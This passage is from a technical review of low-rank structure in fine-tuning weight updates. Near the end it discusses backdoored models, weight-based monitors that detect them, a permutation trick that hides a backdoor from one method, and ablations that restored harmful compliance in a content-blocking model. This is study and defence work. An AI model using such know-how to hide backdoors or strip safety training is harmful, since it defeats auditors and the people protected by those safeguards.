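where each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. For 10,000 pairs, the sum of the signs is typically around 100 in size, so the control keeps only about 1% of the common part. The pair-specific parts stay as large as before. If the common preference shaped the real update, the two updates should therefore look different.

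Removing the task signal hardly changed how concentrated the weight update was. The stable rank was 5.3% of the maximum with real preferences, 5.4% with real preferences and a second seed, and 5.5% in the control. The strongest direction held 5.8% of the energy in the first real update and 5.7% in the control. But on about 190 held-out pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer 65% of the time and its second seed 74%, compared with 51% for the control. Guessing on that many pairs has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so both real runs had clearly learned some preference and the control had not.

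The updates were also equally large, which suggests that the common part was small. A strong, consistent preference signal should have made the real update larger, because steps in similar directions move the weights further than unrelated steps of the same size.

The control run's update had a stable rank of about an eighth of the noise value, even though the run had no preference to learn. This is the best evidence so far that a fine-tuning update can be concentrated without the model learning the intended task. The cause of the concentration is still unknown, because both runs used the same optimizer, starting weights and texts.

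The experiment covers only one small model, which learned its preferences weakly. A model that has learned nothing has a DPO loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and the average loss during the real run was 0.69. Longer training, or answers that show the preference more clearly, might visibly change the spectrum. The control also shares 5,000 correctly marked pairs with the real run. The control's swapped pairs cancel out what these pairs teach, but sharing them still makes the two updates more alike in other ways.

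### Equal stable ranks with different directions

To compare directions as well as singular values, Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of each of two updates, as the columns of matrices $U_A$ and $U_B$, and computed

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\|U_A^\top U_B\|_F^2}{16},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the energy of a matrix. The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if the spaces are perpendicular. If five directions coincided and the rest were perpendicular, it would be 0.31. Two random 16-dimensional spaces in *m* dimensions overlap by 16/*m* on average, which comes to 0.04 over Qwen's matrices and 0.02 over SmolLM2's.

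| Updates compared | Qwen | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of text, different seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| Two of instructions, Wikipedia and code | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Wikipedia and shuffled Wikipedia | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Instructions and shuffled Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Random spaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The training text affects the strongest directions more than the stable rank. On SmolLM2, two runs on the same kind of text overlap about three to four times as much as two runs on different kinds. On Qwen, the difference is smaller but still clear. The strongest directions therefore reflect some of what a run learns, or at least some property of its data.

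Runs on different kinds of text still overlap four to six times as much as random spaces do, likely in part because the runs start from the same pretrained weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks with different starting weights did not share their strongest singular directions, even when trained on the same data in the same order. Those were directions of *W* in networks trained from scratch, but the starting weights may well matter for ΔW too.

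A mean shared by all inputs would act mainly on the input directions. Altaf reports that these gave the same ordering, with smaller overlaps between different kinds of text. The smaller overlaps are only weak evidence against a shared mean as the main source of overlap, because random spaces also overlap less on the input side of Qwen's matrices (0.016 instead of 0.04), and a single shared direction out of 16 would add only 0.06. Comparing just the strongest input direction with the mean activation would be a better test.

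For preference training, the real update overlapped by 0.28 with its second seed and by 0.27 with the half-swapped control. Altaf takes this as a sign that almost none of the update's directions come from learning the preferences. But the comparison favors the control, which used the same pairs as the real update, while the second seed used different pairs with the same preferences. Reversing the sign of a gradient leaves its singular directions unchanged. If the unswapped pairs contribute a matrix *A* and the swapped pairs a matrix *B*, and the two matrices have perpendicular input and output directions, then *A* + *B* and *A* − *B* have the same singular directions. The shared texts could therefore have raised the overlap with the control enough to hide an effect of the preferences. A half-swapped control on new pairs would remove this advantage.

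Directions can follow content much more closely when the training texts differ strongly. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained small student models with LoRA on math solutions written by a teacher model. Each teacher was a weighted mixture of two models, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers briefly. The mixture varied, while the problems, student and training method stayed the same. They then identified the directions shared by updates trained on the long-reasoning teacher and measured how much of those directions later updates kept. The baseline was a set of runs that differed only in which half of the data they used.

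For one pair of models, the first change in the mixture halved the length of the solutions, but the teacher still reasoned before answering, and the students' updates kept 55% of the shared directions. The next change shortened the solutions by a similar factor and nearly eliminated the teacher's reasoning before the answer, and the updates kept only 17%. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the loss of shared directions. However, this is only one pair of models, and Kim and colleagues chose the reference after seeing other results. They note that LoRA runs with the same seed overlap more because they start from the same random matrices, but the contrast remained when they compared different seeds.

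Two fine-tuning runs can learn similar things even when their weight updates overlap little. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), LoRA updates from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.026, yet they changed the model's predictions in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.934. The similarity between updates was low because LoRA initializes one of its two matrices at random and training hardly changes it. Different weight changes can also have similar effects in full fine-tuning, which has no such random matrix.

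### When a model has to memorize random labels

With enough passes over the data, random labels give a network a new and harder task, because it has to store each answer separately. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), which introduced training through a random projection, gives an early example. A small network needed about 750 trained parameters to reach 90% of full accuracy on handwritten digits. A larger network needed 190,000, or 3.8 per label, to reach 90% of full training accuracy on 50,000 digits with random labels. These counts are not ranks, but they show how much more the second network had to store.

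How removing the task signal affects the spectrum depends on the layer and the measure. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained a small network from random weights on handwritten digits, once with true labels and once with shuffled labels, until both runs fitted over 99% of the training data. In the first layer, 6.4% of the squared singular values exceeded the noise edge with true labels and 76% with shuffled labels. Loftus takes this to mean that memorization spreads the change over many directions.

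Part of that gap may reflect the size of the weight change, because Loftus set the noise edge from the untrained weights, and a larger change pushes more singular values over that edge whatever its shape. The entropy effective rank, which does not depend on size, gave the opposite order in this layer, at 61% of the maximum for true labels and 47% for shuffled ones. In a fully connected layer of an image classifier, it was 69% for true labels and 93% for shuffled ones. These figures describe *W* after training from scratch, so they are only a rough guide to ΔW.

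Fine-tuning gives some indirect evidence that memorizing needs more directions. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, fine-tuned BERT on four text-classification tasks after replacing 10 to 60% of the training labels with random ones. They compared a penalty on the energy of ΔW with a penalty on the sum of its singular values. The second penalty, which favours low rank, gave better average accuracy on correctly labelled test data for every task and noise level, by up to 4.6 points. Andriianov and colleagues suggest that an update with fewer effective directions has less capacity to memorize wrong labels.

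If so, removing the task signal can raise or lower concentration. In the half-swapped DPO run, the model saw each pair only once, so it had little chance to memorize. The runs on shuffled words made three passes, but their average loss of about 5.4 suggests little memorization there too. When memorization begins may also matter. For linear networks with several layers, *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes earlier work showing that training learns the strongest patterns first and memorizes noise late. A control with random labels might therefore look like the real run after one pass but very different after fifty.

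### Random labels and the rotation of W

*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that random labels had a large effect on singular directions, which seems to contradict the preference experiment. The researchers pretrained a small image model to fill in hidden parts of photographs, then fine-tuned it to classify photographs from the same collection with either true or random labels. With true labels, the strongest singular vectors of the weights stayed close to the pretrained ones. With random labels, they changed much faster and ended much further away. Yu and colleagues conclude that the stability comes from meaningful structure in the task, not from the optimization itself.

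The two results are compatible because they concern different matrices. Altaf measured the spectrum and directions of ΔW, while Yu and colleagues measured how far the singular vectors of *W* rotated when training added ΔW. Take an update with a single direction and strength *t*:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\t&0\end{pmatrix}$$

ΔW has stable rank 1 and the same singular directions for every *t*. But the strongest output vector of *W* + ΔW has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with that of *W* when *t* is 0.1, and 0.85 when *t* is 1. An update that instead adds 1 to the top-left entry also has rank one, but it leaves the singular directions of *W* unchanged. Rotation therefore depends on the size of the update and on how its directions relate to those of *W*, neither of which affects the stable rank.

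Real models show the same independence. Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two generations of an image model, DINOv2 and DINOv3, to map crops from satellite images. DINOv3's update was less concentrated, with an entropy effective rank of 76% of the maximum, compared with 57% for DINOv2. But the 32 strongest directions of DINOv3's weights changed less. They overlapped by 0.91 with those before fine-tuning, compared with 0.40 for DINOv2.

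Update size could plausibly explain the random-label result too. Across many fine-tuned models, Yu and colleagues found that how far the strongest singular vectors rotated depended mainly on the size of the update relative to the weights. Random labels probably lead to larger updates, because the errors stay large for longer and keep changing the weights. Altaf's preference runs, by contrast, produced updates of equal size with real and half-swapped labels. Yu and colleagues do not report update sizes for their two runs, so the vectors may have rotated faster only because the weights moved further. Rescaling the random-label update to the size of the true-label one and measuring the rotation again would distinguish between the two explanations.

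## What the strongest directions do

The spectrum of an update gives the strength of each direction but not its effect on the model's behaviour. To find that effect, researchers edit the update and rerun the model. Keeping only the strongest directions tests whether they are sufficient for the model's new behaviour, and deleting only those directions tests whether they are necessary. Other researchers leave the update intact and try to interpret its strongest directions, either by finding the texts that activate them or by translating them into words.

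These studies show that strong directions often carry much of what a model has learned, but give much less evidence about why those directions are strong.

### Strength, effect and size

For an input *x*, an update changes a layer's output by

$$\Delta W x=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top x)\,u_i .$$

The effect of a direction depends on its strength and on its inner product with the input, $v_i^\top x$. A direction of strength 3 shifts the output by only 0.3 if the inner product is 0.1, while a direction of strength 1 shifts it by 10 if the inner product is 10. Later layers determine whether the shift changes the text the model generates.

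Keeping only one direction of an update and deleting only that direction can give different answers about whether it causes a behavior. Suppose a model starts answering in French once its activations have shifted by 1 along some line, and two directions of the update each shift them by 2. Either direction is enough on its own, so the model still answers in French if one is deleted. An experiment that tested each direction alone but never deleted one would make each look like the sole cause.

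Truncation also makes the update smaller. If the strongest direction holds a share $p_1$ of the energy, keeping it alone leaves an update $\sqrt{p_1}$ times as large. Restoring the original size means multiplying by $1/\sqrt{p_1}$, the square root of the stable rank. For a direction with 4% of the energy, the factor is five. The rescaled update is no longer a part of the original one, because it moves the weights five times as far along that direction as training did.

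### One direction per matrix after reinforcement learning

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, applied this procedure to models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They kept the strongest singular direction of each weight update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the starting model. Their work builds on that of Cai and colleagues, who found that such rank-one models reason almost as well as the fully trained ones. RELEX, by contrast, keeps one direction of movement over the training steps.

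The direction they kept holds only a small share of the update's energy, and Ye and colleagues note that it would have little effect without being enlarged. If its share is 4%, the rank-one update has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the original update. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a random update would have a similarity of about 0.0002, so the rank-one update is much closer to the original than chance would explain. But its success doesn't show that this direction produces the gain in the trained model, where the direction would be only a fifth as strong.

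Outside mathematics, the rank-one models did worse. For four models whose updates came only from reinforcement learning, Ye and colleagues compared scores on an instruction-following test, two general-knowledge tests and a safety test. The rank-one version lost 2.6 to 7.2 points in 15 of the 16 comparisons and gained 3 points in the other. A fifth model, which had also had supervised training, gained 6 to 21 points on three of the tests. Ye and colleagues suggest that removing the weaker directions undid some of the forgetting caused by that training.

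They conclude that the weaker directions preserve the model's other abilities. The scores of one model, which appears to have started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, suggest a more specific explanation.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After further reinforcement learning | Strongest directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 78.7% | 78.2% | 74.6% |
| General knowledge | 74.6% | 74.3% | 71.2% |
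| Harder general knowledge | 45.0% | 52.9% | 49.6% |
| Safety | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

On three of the four tests, the rank-one model scores below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Deleting weak directions can't remove abilities that the starting model already had, so the enlarged direction must have done some damage. Either the enlargement caused the damage, or the weak directions normally compensate for side effects of the strong one. Adding the strong direction at its original strength, or the weak directions alone, would help distinguish these explanations.

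Ye and colleagues also truncated the update during training, replacing the accumulated update with its strongest direction every ten steps. The model earned lower rewards on the training problems than in ordinary training, but its test accuracy was only slightly lower. They infer that the other directions mostly help the model fit the training set. But scores on the safety test clearly fell, so those directions affected more than the training rewards.

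None of these experiments includes a random direction of the same size or a model with only the strongest direction removed. They support the claim that the strongest direction, at an artificial strength, is sufficient for mathematical reasoning, but they don't test whether it is necessary.

The strongest direction does not seem to be the only rank-one solution. Ye and colleagues trained rank-one LoRA updates, which had almost no cosine similarity with the strongest directions from full fine-tuning. The cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their output vectors times the similarity of their input vectors, so it is near zero if either pair is nearly perpendicular. The output vectors were more similar than the input vectors. Ye and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they think mainly adjusts what the model outputs.

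LoRA's usual initialization would produce the same asymmetry. It starts the input vector *b* at random and the output vector at zero. For plain gradient descent, the first step then moves the output vector in proportion to

$$Gb=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(v_i^\top b)\,u_i ,$$

where the $\sigma_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ now belong to the gradient *G*. This is a mixture of the gradient's output directions in which the strong ones count most. The output vector therefore tends towards the strongest direction from the start, while the input vector stays close to its random starting value.

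### Four directions in a robot policy

The most complete truncation test is in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026), which studied vision-language-action models. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. To produce a movement, part of the model starts from random noise and refines it over a few denoising steps. Small components, which Oh and colleagues call Timestep Modules, convert the current step number into vectors that scale and shift the network's activations. These vectors depend only on the step, not on the images or the instruction.

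After a model called π0.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, 6 to 30 directions held 95% of the energy in the updates to its Timestep Modules. After behaviour cloning, which trains the model to imitate recorded demonstrations, 250 to 650 directions held the same share. Updates to the attention and MLP layers had high rank under both methods.

The Timestep Modules contain only 15 to 28% of the parameters in the part of the model that produces movements, but changes to them account for much of the improvement. Averaged over six combinations of model and benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 60.8% to 86.3%. Keeping only the changes to the Timestep Modules gave 80.9%, while keeping only the changes to the attention and MLP layers gave 66.6%. GR00T N1.5 was an exception. Its success rate rose from 54.4% to 90.3% with the full update, but only to 61.3% with the Timestep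 Module changes alone and 57.9% with the attention and MLP changes alone, so most of its gain required both.

Oh and colleagues then split the update to each matrix in the Timestep Modules into its four strongest directions and the rest. They kept the strongest directions at their original strength. The table gives success rates for π0.5, with all other layers at their starting values.

| Benchmark | Starting model | All directions | Four strongest only | Four strongest removed |
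|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 85.0% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 79.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | 95.4% | 99.0% | 96.6% | 51.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 82.8% | 91.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% |
| ManiSkill | 42.2% | 87.5% | 88.4% | 53.8% |
| MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.6% | 66.6% | 22.6% |
| CALVIN | 61.8% | 87.0% | 86.7% | 48.7% |

The four strongest directions alone produce nearly all of the gain on most benchmarks, and removing them eliminates it on five of the six. They matter less in GR00T N1.6, whose success rate rose from 75.6% to 84.8% with the Timestep Modules' full update and still reached 81.2% without them. Oh and colleagues report that rounding added high-rank noise to the GR00T updates.

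The updates have low rank because the matrices received few distinct inputs. During reinforcement learning, π0.5 used five denoising steps on the LIBERO tasks and GR00T used four, so each matrix that produces the scaling and shifting vectors received only five or four distinct inputs, and the rank of its gradient could not exceed that number. GR00T's updates needed three or four directions, which is within this limit. The higher counts for π0.5 are also plausible, because training slightly changes the inputs and Adam can raise the rank of a step. Behaviour cloning normally draws the timestep from a continuous range. When Oh and colleagues restricted it to the same few timesteps, its updates also had low rank.

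The strongest directions therefore produce the learned function, but there are few of them because there were few distinct inputs. A module that received only five inputs could store nearly everything it learned in five directions, so removing four of them was bound to hurt performance.

Oh and colleagues say the low rank is absent from image and video models that also generate outputs by denoising, where the updates to similar modules needed 29 to 80% of the available rank. Their detailed results are more mixed. Two versions of an image model had lower-rank updates in some of these modules than the other models did, and attention and MLP layers held about 90 to 99% of the energy in every model.

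They did not compare the truncated updates with random directions of the same energy, but they did use random vectors in a related test. In that test, they adjusted the trained robot's activations along the changes that reinforcement learning had made to the shifting vectors, which raised success rates by 2 to 4 points on five benchmarks. Random vectors of equal length changed success rates by −2.6 to +0.5 points.

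### The same singular values with random directions

Altaf took the weight update between the base and instruction-following versions of Qwen3-0.6B, kept its singular values, and replaced all its directions. The test was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% |
| Base model + Gaussian update of the same size | 4.1% and 4.8% (two draws) |
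| Base model + real singular values, random directions | 5.8% |
| Instruction-following model | 64.5% |

The update with random directions has exactly the same rank as the real one by every measure, but it destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. The singular values alone therefore cannot show whether an update helps or harms.

Part of the fall came from answers that ran past the length limit, as 29 to 59% did after the random updates. Even among the finished answers, only 7 to 8% were correct, compared with 63% for the base model. The different question formats for the two real models don't explain the damage either. When Altaf added the real update to the base model's weights and tested the result in the base model's format, it scored only 19.9% because most answers ran too long, but 42% of the finished answers were correct.

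Altaf randomized all of the update's directions at once, so the experiment shows that they matter as a group but doesn't isolate the effect of the strongest ones. Randomizing only the top few in one run and only the rest in another would show whether the useful directions are among the strongest.

### Shrinking the whole update works as well

Some methods try to improve a model by weakening the directions that a rank measure classifies as unimportant. Timber, from Wu and colleagues, computes the entropy effective rank of ΔW, keeps that many of the strongest directions, and multiplies the rest by a factor such as 0.2. For Qwen3-0.6B, this leaves 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy unchanged.

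Altaf compared Timber with two larger edits on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. One used the much lower stable rank as its cut-off and halved the remaining directions. The other shrank every direction equally, leaving the update the same size as the first edit did.

| Edit | Energy left at full strength | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62.3% | 85.1% |
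| Timber, weak directions × 0.2 | 98.9% | 62.3% | 85.3% |
| Stable-rank cut-off, weak directions × 0.5 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 86.9% |
| Whole update × 0.75 on average | 0% | 65.8% | 87.8% |

Shrinking the whole update gained 3.4 points on a single attempt, and neither edit based on a cut-off gained more than 0.6. On this test, the size of the update mattered more than which directions the edit weakened.

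The result did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Uniform shrinking lowered average accuracy there by 3.1 points, though the uncertainty range included zero. Wu and colleagues reported that Timber raised accuracy on these questions by 5.1 points. Altaf measured a gain of 0.9 points, plus or minus about three, using a somewhat different test procedure.

Altaf also deleted the weak directions and tested the model on the first 300 GSM8K problems. Deleting the directions that Timber treats as unimportant, which held 1.1% of the energy, had no measurable effect. Deleting everything below the stable-rank cut-off, which held 59% of the energy, lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The remaining directions, roughly an eighth of the total, were enough for most of the model's performance. Again, Altaf did not test removing only the strongest directions.

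Very different ways of compressing an update can also preserve its effect. Altaf cites BitDelta, a method that keeps only the sign of each entry and one scale per matrix, with little loss. If the entries are normally distributed, the compressed update has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the original, though its singular values may be quite different. Altaf also cites Delta-CoMe, a compression study that found that truncating an update to low rank on its own hurt performance. So even if a few directions are sufficient in one experiment, that doesn't make low rank the only compact description of what the model learned.

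### Splitting an update along the pretrained directions

Qi and colleagues divided updates by their relation to the pretrained weights. If $U_0$ and $V_0$ contain the output and input directions of the pretrained matrix, then

$$P=U_0^\top\,\Delta W\,V_0$$

expresses the update in terms of those directions. The diagonal of *P* strengthens or weakens existing input-output pairs. The other entries connect an existing input direction to a different output direction. When the matrix is not square, part of ΔW can also lie outside *P*, in directions that the pretrained matrix did not use. The three parts are perpendicular, so their energies add up to the energy of ΔW.

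Removing the diagonal part rarely hurt the models' scores in mathematics. That alone is weak evidence, because this part usually held no more than about 1% of the energy. Qi and colleagues therefore compared this with removing random parts of the same energy. In most cases neither removal had a measurable effect. Only two training sequences had enough energy on the diagonal for a useful comparison, and they gave opposite results. In one, removing the diagonal lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part lowered it by 15.2. In the other, which involved a small model distilled from a much larger one, removing the diagonal hurt the score more than removing a random part.

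Without the diagonal part of its update, the small model often kept reconsidering its answer and never finished. It wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46. A part of the update that only rescales existing directions can therefore control an important behaviour.

After reinforcement learning, either of the other two parts alone often recovered much of the gain, and combining them added little. The two parts share no directions, so the useful change was present in two separate places. An experiment that kept only one part would have shown that it was sufficient, but not that the other was too.

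The four intervention studies differ in which controls they ran.

| Study | Kept only the strongest directions | Removed only the strongest directions | Comparison of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Yes, one per matrix, enlarged | No | None |
| Oh and colleagues | Yes, four per matrix | Yes | Random vectors, but only for adjusting activations |
| Altaf | Yes, about an eighth | No | Random directions and uniform shrinking |
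| Qi and colleagues | No, kept parts defined by the pretrained weights | No, removed parts defined the same way | Random removal, informative in two cases |

### Using strong directions as a monitor

If strong directions carry new behaviours, unusual activity along them should reveal when a model is using one of those behaviours. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer, the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix. For every token, their monitor measures the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It records each direction's range of similarities on ordinary conversations, then flags any text that produces a similarity outside that range.

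The false-alarm rate has a provable upper limit. If ordinary texts arrive in random order, the *n*th text has a 1/*n* probability of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/*n* probability of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A 32-layer model has 1,280 monitored directions, so the limit falls to 1% after 256,000 texts. The actual rate can be lower because one unusual text may set new extremes along several directions at once.

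Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears. They also tested it on models trained to forget a subject or to block harmful content. They measured the false alarm rates on ordinary conversations.

| What fine-tuning added | Inputs flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93–100% | 0.6% |
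| Backdoor, LoRA, five trigger types | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Forgetting hazardous knowledge | 36% | 0.7% |
| Blocking harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

The lowest detection rate for a backdoor came from a model whose trigger words were also common in the ordinary conversations. Detection was much better when Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the experiment with different trigger words.

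The informative direction was not always the strongest. In one backdoored model, the twelfth strongest direction of a matrix in an early attention layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful.

Changing the activations gave some causal evidence. Zhong and Raghunathan removed the activations' component along selected directions in a model trained to lose its ability to answer hazardous biology questions, and recovered 77% of its original performance. In the model trained to block harmful content, this method combined with a short prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%. Such changes had the least effect on the model trained to forget Harry Potter, even though the monitor flagged 91% of the relevant texts.

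Monitoring the strongest directions of the fine-tuned weights *W* instead of ΔW worked perfectly for some models and hardly better than chance for others. Subtracting the base model's weights therefore made the method much more reliable.

They also searched for unknown behaviours in instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They passed a million conversations through each model, and a language model summarized the texts with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. The summaries mentioned emojis for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. In a separate test, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

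The directions gave an incomplete picture of the training data. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the OLMo training data that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but no direction's summary mentioned it. They suggest that some content in the data may not change the model much.

### Translating directions into words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated strong directions directly into tokens. They took the four strongest output directions from the same two kinds of matrix, estimated how later layers would transform each one, and used the model's output layer to rank all tokens in the vocabulary. They studied versions of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors, such as one that made the model mention whales after a trigger.

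The best method ranked a word naming the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words in advance, so this figure is not a detection rate. The result shows that strong directions contain information about the backdoor, but an auditor who doesn't already know the backdoor might not recognize it.

For each backdoor, they also trained a matched control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent discoveries were false. In one backdoored model, the method had found words related to refusing requests, but the backdoor was not their source. In the other case, the input directions of matrices that read the activations pointed towards the trigger, but they did so just as strongly in a control that had learned no backdoor.

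The false result for the trigger is unsurprising because an update's input directions reflect the training texts. A trigger that appears often in those texts can strongly affect these directions even if the model learns no special response to it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also show that someone can hide a backdoor from this method without changing what the network computes. Suppose two hidden units feed an output with weights 1 and 3. If the units swap places, along with their incoming weights, the network computes the same function. But the output weights are now 3 and 1, so subtracting the old ones gives a change of 2 and −2. Permuting thousands of units produces a large ΔW that can hide the real change. Ordinary fine-tuning does not permute units, but the example shows that the spectrum depends on how a network stores a function as well as on the function itself.

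In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) scored each token instead of using singular directions. The score measures how strongly the changes in early layers act on a token, compared with several clean fine-tuned models. Part of the trigger ranked first among about 50,000 tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method initially flagged two of six clean models, but it flagged none after Khilar rescaled the updates to a common size.

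The comparison with clean models was essential because, without it, the token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tuning runs had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the raw score therefore came from the shared base model, which agrees with the finding that the strongest directions of different fine-tuning runs overlap more than expected by chance.

Khilar then reset every weight the method had examined to its value before fine-tuning, and the backdoor still worked on 97% of attempts. The backdoor did not depend on those weights, even though they contained a readable trace of the trigger. A readable direction may likewise be a by-product of learning rather than the part that produces the behaviour.

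### A useful direction can be strong for other reasons

Removing a direction from an update can show what the direction does, but not why it is strong. In the earlier example, a layer needed equally large corrections in 100 input directions, but after one step a single direction held 99% of the update's energy. Removing that direction would have undone most of what the layer had learned so far, yet it dominated because the inputs were uneven and training was short.

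The output and input vectors of a direction can have different causes. Suppose a layer learns to add the same vector *s* to its output for every token, which makes the model write more formally. If the layer's inputs have a large mean μ, gradient descent stores much of this change in a direction proportional to $s\mu^\top$. The task determines *s*, while μ comes from the existing activations. Translating *s* into words could correctly reveal formality, and removing the direction could eliminate the formal style, even though much of the direction's strength comes from μ.

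Petrowitsch and colleagues reported results that fit this division. They identified the hidden behaviour from output directions in most settings, but could also find the trigger from input directions in the control. Output directions are therefore better evidence of learned content than input directions, but neither explains why the update is concentrated.

### One direction per matrix is not one place in the network

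A rank-one update to each matrix still changes the whole network. Qwen3-8B has 252 attention and MLP matrices across 36 layers, and all of them change, so the update is localized in directions but not in layers. It also doesn't identify a circuit, a particular set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. Finding one would require removing the changes from some layers or components while keeping them in others, as Oh and colleagues did with the Timestep Modules.

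Redundancy makes it harder to tell which layers matter. In a 32-layer model, Khilar found that no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were. Testing each layer separately would have suggested that none mattered.

Rank-one LoRA adapters can localize a change much more tightly. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues used a single rank-one adapter to produce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One direction in one matrix can therefore be enough to cause a large change in behaviour, though, as with other LoRA results, this is evidence only of sufficiency. The change was localized only in the weights, since it affected the model's answers on many subjects.
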